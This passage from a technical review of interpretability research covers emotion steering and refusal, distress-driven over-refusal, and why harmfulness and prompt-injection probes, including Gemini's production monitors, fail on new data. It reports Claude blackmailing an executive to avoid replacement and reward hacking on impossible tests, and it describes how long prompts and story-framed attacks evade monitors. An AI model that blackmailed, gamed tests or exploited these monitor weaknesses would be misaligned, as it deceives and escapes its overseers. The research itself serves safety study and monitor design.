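Suppose the two entries of a vector stand for valence and arousal, and the output vectors are (−1, −2) for "I" and (1, 1) for "Here". Raising arousal by 1 lowers the score of "I" by 2 and raises the score of "Here" by 1. The odds of "Here" relative to "I" increase by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. Once the model has written "Here", it will probably answer the request.

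In Llama, the output vectors of refusal tokens did lie towards the unpleasant and calm side of the plane, and those of compliance tokens towards the pleasant side. Steering changed the probability of a refusal token at the start of the reply, and the refusal rate followed closely:

| Arousal steering | Probability of starting with a refusal token | HarmBench refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
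| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

This fits lexical mediation, but it would also happen if steering first changed the model's decision and the opening words followed from that. To test whether the words themselves matter, the researchers recorded the 21 tokens' scores at the start of the reply and held them fixed for the rest of it. Refusal fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect.

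Freezing the scores interferes with more than the choice between refusing and answering. After writing "I", a model normally gives "can't" a high score and "I" a low one. With the scores frozen, "I" keeps the high score it had as an opening word, and "can't" keeps whatever score it had in that position, which makes it hard for the model to write its usual refusal. Random tokens are a weak control because most have negligible scores throughout. A better test would be to freeze the scores of common opening words unrelated to refusal and check whether the replies still make sense.

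The combined test doesn't support the explanation either. Lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusal by 3.5 points under normal conditions, from 86.5% to 90.0%. With the tokens frozen, the same steering raised it by 18 points, from 26.0% to 44.0%. The steering effect was larger with the tokens frozen, although Sun and colleagues conclude that freezing makes it collapse. Arousal steering must therefore have some influence that freezing the tokens did not block.

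They also looked for neurons that promote refusal words. Ablating the 500 neurons most closely aligned with those words lowered refusal by about 5%, while ablating random neurons changed it by no more than 0.5%. The aligned neurons therefore play a small part in refusal.

### A shared vocabulary or a shared concept

If lexical mediation is correct, emotion and refusal are linked mostly through vocabulary. Words like "can't" and "sorry" have a negative tone in ordinary text, so a shift in tone makes them more or less likely. The model would not need to represent refusing as an emotional act, and how it represents emotion would reveal little about how it decides to refuse.

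Vocabulary also plays a part in how researchers find refusal directions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) chooses among candidate vectors with a score based on how likely the model is to begin with a token such as "I":

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

This favours vectors that change the opening words. It is a reasonable quick measure of refusal, but two interventions can look related because both affect the same few words. The paper therefore also uses a separate safety classifier to check replies to harmful requests, as Arditi and colleagues did.

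An appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper compares the emotion plane with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. The angle between them is 86.5° (cosine 0.061), so the plane contains only about 0.4% of the refusal direction's squared length. That part points towards negative valence (−0.058) and low arousal (−0.021), as lexical mediation predicts. As with the moral subspace, whether 0.061 is more than chance depends on the null. The typical chance cosine for a plane is 0.022 if Llama's activations use all 4,096 dimensions equally, but about 0.45 if they effectively use only ten.

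The overlap is also too small for arousal steering to work by cancelling the refusal direction. Raising arousal by 0.30 moves the activation along the refusal direction by only 0.30 × 0.021 = 0.006. Subtracting the refusal direction at the same strength moves the activation by the full 0.30, and this lowered refusal to 2.0%. Arousal must work mainly through the output words or changes in later layers.

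Several results don't fit a purely lexical explanation well. The average output vectors for refusal and compliance tokens differ by 0.023 in valence but only about 0.007 in arousal, so valence steering should affect these tokens roughly three times as much. In the experiments, however, arousal had the more consistent effect. The paper also gives the direction between the two groups as 256°, which would mean they differ mostly in arousal, but its own averages imply about 197°.

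Arousal also affected sycophancy. Lowering it by 0.30 reduced how often Llama agreed with the user's political opinion from 78% to 61%, and raising it by the same amount increased agreement to 84%. An effect on words like "can't" or "Here" doesn't easily explain this, because the questions were multiple-choice and the model had little need for those words. Either the answer options had emotional tones of their own, or arousal affected something broader, such as the tendency to go along with the user.

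But the results don't clearly support a shared concept of emotion either. When the researchers rated the tone of steered text from 1 to 5, the strongest arousal steering had raised arousal by 0.50 and the strongest positive valence steering had raised it by 0.49. If emotional intensity controlled refusal, both kinds of steering should have reliably lowered refusal.

Another appendix reports that adding any one of the vectors for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy and sadness raised Llama's refusal rate on HarmBench. At a strength of 0.30, joy raised it from 86.5% to 95.5% and excitement to 93.8%. Llama had rated both emotions as very pleasant and highly activated, so based on the two axes, they should have lowered refusal.

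The way the researchers built the vectors may explain this. Each emotion vector is the difference between emotional and neutral text, so all 27 include whatever emotional texts have in common. The researchers subtracted the average emotion vector before finding the axes, which removed this shared part. If the shared part makes a model more likely to refuse, adding joy could increase refusal even though raising arousal reduces it. Steering with the average emotion vector alone would test this.

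### Distressed wording and over-refusal

Emotional language in a request can also affect refusal without any steering. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added statements of distress, such as "I feel deeply distressed", to 512 requests from four safety-testing datasets without changing the requests themselves. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained no substantive answer, even if it offered comfort.

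Distress raised the refusal rate on benign requests from 18.23% to 21.35% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% in Qwen3-8B. The Llama increase amounts to only a few of the 128 benign test requests, but the Qwen increase is substantial. Distress barely changed how the models treated harmful requests, which they almost never answered with or without it.

This is hard to reconcile with the steering results if we treat distress as unpleasant and high in arousal, as Miao and colleagues do, because raising arousal lowered refusal. Negative valence may have outweighed arousal. Distressing text may also affect activations differently from how its human description suggests. When Sun and colleagues began prompts with sentences such as "Your friend Bob is dead", the activations moved towards low arousal as well as negative valence. The prefix with the largest shift increased refusal by 30%. Measuring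 the *EmoRSS* prompts along the same two axes would help to distinguish these explanations.

Miao and colleagues instead measured how far distress moved activations along a refusal direction, which they found by training a probe to distinguish refused from answered requests. Distress moved activations for benign requests towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, but hardly moved those for harmful requests. They also built a refusal subspace from the 32 sparse autoencoder features closest to the probe's direction, and estimated the average shift that distress caused within it.

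Subtracting that shift removed only part of the effect:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign refusals, no distress | 18.23% | 5.73% |
| Benign refusals, with distress | 21.35% | 22.92% |
| After subtracting the estimated shift | 20.83% | 18.75% |
| Share of the increase removed | 17% | 24% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same length left the refusal rate unchanged in both models. The refusal subspace therefore seems to carry some of the effect of distress, but most of that effect must work outside that subspace or appear at layers and tokens where the researchers did not intervene.

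The final method subtracts 20 times the estimated shift in Llama and 10 times in Qwen, which lowers the refusal rate on benign requests to 7.29% in both. In Llama, this is well below the rate without any distress. At this strength, the intervention reduces over-refusal in general and does much more than reverse the effect of emotion. It may be useful in practice, although Qwen's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 65.0 to 61.5.

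Shared wording could also explain some of the over-refusal. Sympathetic replies and refusals can both begin with "I'm sorry", and Qwen gave sympathetic but substantive answers to 61 of the 128 distressed benign requests. Distress may make a sympathetic opening more likely, and that opening may sometimes lead the model into a refusal. Starting every reply with the same neutral words would show how much of the over-refusal depends on the opening.

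### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues provide more extensive evidence that emotion vectors affect a model's behaviour, but they did not measure how steering changes its refusal rate. They first checked whether the vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. When it rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, even though the user said they felt great.

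They also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned the choices into chess-style Elo scores. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the Elo scores predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

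The researchers then tested two kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, an AI email assistant learns that it faces replacement and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, the model has to write code that passes an impossible speed test, but can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often the model committed blackmail or reward hacking, with steering at 5% of the activations' typical length.

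| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "calm" | Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, reward hacking increased from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to 70% with strong steering towards it. The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

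Valence alone doesn't explain these effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail. Steering towards anger raised it at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while steering away from them made replies harsher. The result for "calm" conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding that lower arousal reduces sycophancy. But "calm" is also pleasant, and the two studies used different tests, one with multiple-choice opinions and the other with free-text replies to implausible claims.

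The evidence on refusal comes from individual examples. When a user asked for ways to get young, low-income players to spend more on a gambling-like game, the "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm and less active once it refused. In transcripts from the model's training, the same vector was active on refusals of harmful requests. But the researchers found these examples by looking for text that strongly activated the vector, so the examples don't show how often the vector is active in refusals.

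In one example, steering changed the model's response from refusal to agreement. The unsteered model declined to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people. With moderate steering towards "blissful", it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Stronger steering made it lose track of the subject, so the model may have partly misread the request instead of becoming more willing to help with fraud. Sun and colleagues found the opposite effect, with joy increasing refusal. The results could differ because Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average across emotions from each vector, which removes the part that all emotions share, though one example is weak evidence.

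Post-training also connects emotion and refusal indirectly. In Claude, it made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before the reply, and vectors such as "playful" and "exuberant" less active. It also lowered the model's preference for unsafe activities. The Llama steering results would predict this combination of lower arousal and valence with more reluctance to do harm. But post-training changes many things at once, so one change may not have caused the other.

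Peiris suggests that the vectors might represent situations more than emotions. If so, "desperate" may partly represent having few options left. This would explain why steering towards it increased reward hacking without making the model sound desperate, although a real emotion representation could also affect actions without affecting tone. Peiris also points to Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had a similar effect to one for paranoia. Perhaps both made the model treat the situation as needing care.

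If a model refuses because it recognises a type of situation, an emotion vector will predict refusal only where that situation usually comes with the emotion. A calmly worded request for help with a crime might then activate neither the anger nor the fear vector but still lead to a refusal.

### How much of sentiment the emotion directions contain

Emotion is a much better proxy for sentiment than for refusal. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) compared emotion and sentiment in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used GoEmotions texts to find directions for four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions, and computed a sentiment direction as the difference in means between positive and negative texts, much as Tigges and colleagues did.

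They measured the overlap as *coverage*, the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the emotion directions. This is the square of the measure that Reblitz-Richardson used for the moral subspace. Coverage was 41% to 67%, depending on the model, the dataset and whether they first removed patterns common in neutral text. Random spaces of the same size covered about 1% or less. That comparison is too generous because they drew the random directions with all dimensions treated equally, even though a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text at the layers they studied.

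The same component also hid much of the similarity between the concepts. On tweets, the direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions had a cosine similarity with the sentiment direction of only 0.08 in the smaller model and 0.17 in the larger one. Removing the component raised these similarities to 0.72 and 0.66. It also made steering more effective. In the smaller model, the emotion direction without the component changed the balance between the answers "positive" and "negative" by 0.393, almost the same as the 0.398 for the sentiment direction. The largest effect among 50 random directions was 0.187.

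Probes that used only a tweet's positions along the eight emotion directions classified its sentiment with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. Probes that used the full activations scored 91.7% and 93.5%. The emotion directions therefore contained most of the sentiment information that a simple classifier could use.

Ablation gives weaker evidence that the models rely on this information. Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy on tweets by more than nine points in both models, but it also changed the activations much more than removing a random space did. When the researchers matched the size of the change, removing emotion lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing random directions in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra loss was less than one point and not statistically significant after correction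 for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism", since the emotion directions may work only because they contain sentiment.

The eight emotion directions contained at least 40% of the sentiment direction's squared length, while the valence–arousal plane contained about 0.4% of the refusal direction's. The comparison is uneven because the studies used different models, and the emotion directions span seven dimensions while the plane has only two. Measuring sentiment and refusal against the same emotion space in one model would be a simple way to check whether the gap is this large.

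## Harmfulness probes that fail on new data

A harmfulness probe can guard a deployed model only if it works on requests unlike those in its training data. Several studies have tested such probes on *out-of-distribution data*, which comes from a different source than the training data, and the probes often do much worse on it than ordinary tests suggest. Truth probes have had some success on new data, with about 95% accuracy on a new set of statements in one of Du and colleagues' tests. If harmfulness probes were as reliable on new data, a few hundred labelled requests would be enough to train an inexpensive monitor.

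### Accurate on familiar requests, poor on new ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer's activations at the last token of each request. The probes were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. When trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested on other requests from the same two datasets, the probes were almost always more than 98% accurate.

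For the harder test, they trained the probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on three datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests the probe labels "malicious". Dolly, a general instruction dataset, contains only harmless requests, so accuracy on it is the share labeled "benign". The table gives the range of accuracy across seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

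| Test data | Correct label | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | Both occur | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| HarmBench | Malicious | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench | Malicious | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |
| Dolly | Benign | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |

A badly placed threshold could produce figures like these even if the probe ranked requests well. Harmful requests in a new dataset might score lower than those in the training data but still higher than harmless ones, as happened with low-resource languages.

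The Dolly results show that the threshold was not the only problem. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless ones in Dolly. For example, the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. A probe that reliably ranked harmful requests above harmless ones would not do this at any threshold.

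Sentence form may explain the reversal. The two harmful training sets are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly commands, so a probe could do well in training by flagging questions. It would then miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mostly commands, and flag some of the many questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this particular explanation.

The choice of layer matters less. In three of the models, probes on the first, middle and last layers flagged between 23% and 46% of AdvBench. Post-training made no consistent difference either, with accuracy of 33% to 47% in the base versions and 34% to 43% in the chat versions.

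### Harmless content in the same sentences

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same data. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%, so those datasets are too easy for high accuracy to reveal much about a probe. The 	probes may still not rely on words themselves, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons.

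The next experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This changes the correct label from "malicious" to "benign". GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions. The table shows accuracy in three models with Alpaca as the harmless training data.

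| Text | Correct label | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Malicious | 99.0–99.5% | 98.6–99.5% |
| Harmful content replaced | Benign | 20.6–26.4% | 21.0–36.5% |
| Replaced, then rephrased | Benign | 82.7–99.8% | 90.5–100% |

Across all the datasets in this experiment, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. One caption in the paper describes this as maintaining "high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", but that would be true only if "malicious" were still the right label for the harmless versions. The main text correctly treats the result as a failure.

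These results are good evidence that the probes respond to phrasing, but some of the replacements were odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", and a probe might react to strange text as well as to familiar sentence structure.

The recovery after rephrasing may not show that the probes recognise harmless content. They tend to label anything unfamiliar as benign, including most of AdvBench when they have not trained on it, so they might label the rephrased text benign only because it no longer resembles the harmful training data. One test would be to rephrase the original harmful requests in the same way and see whether the probes label those benign too.

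Individual words also caused false positives. The safe requests in XSTest contain alarming words, and the probes classified 40% to 80% of these requests as harmful.

When the researchers asked Gemma, Llama and Qwen directly whether requests were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The probes therefore did poorly because training on these datasets did not lead them to the relevant information, not because the models cannot recognise harm.

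### Why the truth figures are not a fair comparison

The truth probes were trained on five datasets, while each harmfulness probe had only one source of harmful requests. The gap between the truth probes' 95% and these 0% to 43% is therefore not enough to show that truth generalises and harmfulness doesn't.

True and false statements about cities have the same structure, but in the harmfulness study, all the malicious requests came from one source and all the benign requests came from another. Any difference between the sources could therefore predict the label.

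Accuracy also means something different in the two tests. A probe that gives every input the same label scores about 50% on a balanced set of true and false statements, but 0% or 100% on AdvBench, depending on the label.

Truth probes also fail on new data when their training data is narrow. As described earlier, some failed on negated statements, and one trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to other facts. A fair comparison would train truth and harmfulness probes on the same number of sources, include both labels in each source, and report AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

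### Holding out one dataset at a time

Training on many sources removes one of these differences. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged two closely related datasets, and trained probes with one dataset left out each time. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and *prompt injections* (instructions that an attacker hides in emails or other material an AI agent reads).

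A logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test data come from the same datasets. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The drop was similar for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.999 to 0.920, and larger for two small Qwen models, from 0.998 to 0.845 for one and from 0.998 to 0.829 for the other.

At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. In the same model, the probes trained on one harmful dataset had flagged at most 41.7% and 29.0%, respectively. More varied training data probably helped, although the studies also differ in their classifiers and the kinds of attack they cover.

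Results for any one dataset remained hard to predict. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of one set of injections, but a probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them. Reading activations from a token just before the reply, instead of one at the end of the user's message, raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on a set of injected emails from 71% to 29%.

A probe might do well in cross-validation by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising one of these sources reveals the label. A classifier identified the source from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. But Fomin also found an accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points when looking only at datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels.

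When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points. It should have risen if source recognition were a separate shortcut. Detection of the injected emails rose by 21.4 points, but detection of another kind of injection fell by 34.4. The information about source and harm seems to overlap, as expected when a dataset contains only one kind of attack. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the examples and training against source recognition, improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that source cues cause the gap.

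Adding training data from more sources doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations. Training them on additional datasets consistently improved detection of scheming, but it barely changed or worsened detection of some other kinds of misbehaviour.

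Changing the prompt has helped more. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUROC on new datasets by up to about four points on average. In Llama, the score on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 out of 100. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign" in Llama and Gemma. The request to classify seems to make malicious and benign messages easier to separate, whatever the labels mean. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

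### Punctuation and grammatical form

A surface cue can be as simple as a full stop. In the data that Llorente-Saguer (2026) used for *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. This cue is especially likely to affect probes that read the last token, because that token may be the full stop.

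Grammatical form is harder to remove, because rewriting a command as a statement changes more than one character. To separate form from content, a researcher needs all four combinations: a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful statement and a harmless statement. Suppose they score 11, 10, 3 and 2 along some direction. Form changes the score by 8 and content by 1, so their shares of the variance are:

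$$\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 98.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5^2}{4^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.5\%$$

A threshold of 5 would flag both commands and neither statement, so the probe would in effect detect commands. The direction still contains some information about content, because the harmful version scores higher within each form. When form accounts for a large share of the variance, a single threshold will mostly respond to form, but the model may still represent harm, and another direction may separate the content better.

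*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports much the same pattern for prompt injection. It tests a direction in Qwen3-8B that detects injected instructions. The direction flagged 98% of harmless commands placed in the same wrapper as the attacks, nearly as many as the malicious ones. It was not responding to length, because it never flagged a long harmless narrative.

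They then kept the wrapper fixed and varied only the goal of the command. Malicious and harmless goals were still separable, with an average score of 0.97 out of 1 across layers 20 to 32. The score fell to 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects. A signal for harm was therefore present, but the original direction mostly responded to the presence of an instruction.

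### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A direction fitted using one harmful dataset can work well on some new data. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, then fitted a direction to them. Averaged over 12 small models, it separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.961, and it did equally well on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Both training sets consist mainly of commands, so grammatical form was less useful for telling them apart than it would have been if the harmful requests were questions. The method also combined activations from all the tokens in a request instead of using only the last.

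A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful requests when the false-positive rate must be low. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3, a direction taken from the base model had an AUROC of 0.922. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for the instruction-tuned model's own direction.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, applied a similar method to harder cases. Each test pair contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic in similar wording, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz again derived the directions from AdvBench and Alpaca, in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

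The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. With the threshold from the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but a probe can rank requests correctly within each pair even when no single threshold separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. For example, if the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 in one pair and 6 and 4 in another, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 6 also blocks the legitimate one at 7. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates on other pairs was still 23% to 33%.

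This problem did not show up on XSTest, where the same probes blocked at most 1.2% of safe requests. A low false alarm rate on XSTest therefore does little to show that a probe will allow legitimate work on dangerous topics. Wang and colleagues found false alarm rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest, but with different training data, tokens and thresholds.

Training classifiers on matched pairs largely restored the distinction. In the three models where Schwarz tried this, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two separate collections. But classifiers that used only the text did about as well on the main set, so this success may depend partly on wording.

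Two other methods used about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and adjusted for the directions in which activations vary most. Without training on matched pairs, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other collections, they blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones.

Matched examples have also helped with prompt injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe flagged 80% of the harmless counterparts of attacks in applications it was trained on. Adding such counterparts to the training data lowered that rate to 17%. Some of the benefit carried over to new applications, where false alarms fell from 57% to 22%.

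### Why harmless examples are not enough

Harmful examples are unpleasant to collect, and no collection is complete, so it would be convenient to learn what harmless text looks like and flag anything different. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on replies instead of requests. The method averages the embeddings (vectors representing whole texts) of safe replies and scores a new reply by its cosine similarity to that average.

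If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the average embeddings of safe and unsafe replies, and every embedding has length 1, the expected difference in score between safe and unsafe replies is:

$$\frac{|\mu_s|^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{|\mu_s|}$$

The average score of safe replies minus that of unsafe ones can be negative. If $\mu_s$ is (0.6, 0.2) and $\mu_u$ is (0.8, 0), safe replies score 0.63 on average and unsafe ones 0.76, so the unsafe replies look more "similar to safe". Using the difference $\mu_s - \mu_u$ = (−0.2, 0.2) as the direction corrects the order, giving average scores of −0.08 for safe replies and −0.16 for unsafe ones. Safe examples alone can't determine this direction, because they contain no information about $\mu_u$.

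Kadadekar compared the two scores using four embedding models. On two human-labeled datasets where the safe and unsafe replies answered the same prompts, similarity to the safe average had an AUROC of 0.457 to 0.545, close to guessing. The difference between the averages scored 0.588 to 0.738. A classifier that used only 12 style features, such as length and punctuation, beat similarity to the safe average in every comparison. The difference between the averages did better than the style classifier, but its modest scores show that the task is harder when the topic doesn't reveal whether a reply is safe.

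This result applies to methods that measure similarity to a single average, and to any claim that a direction represents safety because safe examples lie along it. It doesn't rule out methods that also learn how widely harmless text varies.

### What made probes work for Gemini

Google has deployed probes that detect misuse in Gemini, which shows that fragile probes can become useful with enough work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their data included harmless security questions because legitimate security work looks much like an attack.

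Long prompts caused the clearest failure. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed in long prompts full of code. Averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack each score 10, and 980 tokens of ordinary code each score −1. The average is:

$$\frac{20 \times 10 + 980 \times (-1)}{1000} = -0.78$$

With a threshold of 0, the probe misses the attack.

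An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, but one trained on short prompts still missed 87.9% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data lowered this to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. The alternative the researchers selected takes weighted averages of the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. In the example above, a window inside the attack averages 10, however much code surrounds it.

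| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, short training data | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long training data | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest token scores, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
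| Selected probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Taking the highest score in a prompt can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high. One design that used individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over short windows of tokens avoids most of these false alarms.

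The selected probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.5% of the adaptive attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised a harmful request as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues report an overall error of 2.64% for this probe, but that figure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting suits a service where attacks are rare, but it makes the overall figure a poor guide to how many attacks get through.

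The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to the larger model. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

A probe's false alarm rate can rise on new data even when the topic stays the same. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes with two text classifiers on replies written by Qwen2.5-32B. The probes had AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982, and the text classifiers had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996. When the researchers set thresholds to give 1% false alarms on one set of replies, the probes gave 2.5% to 6.8% on the test set. Probes need far less compute to run, so combining them with a text classifier can still be worthwhile.

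Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics, using the base model Gemma 2 9B. The attention probe had the highest median AUROC, at 0.983, and the selected design scored 0.979. A developer with only these results would have had good reason to choose the attention probe, but it missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts.
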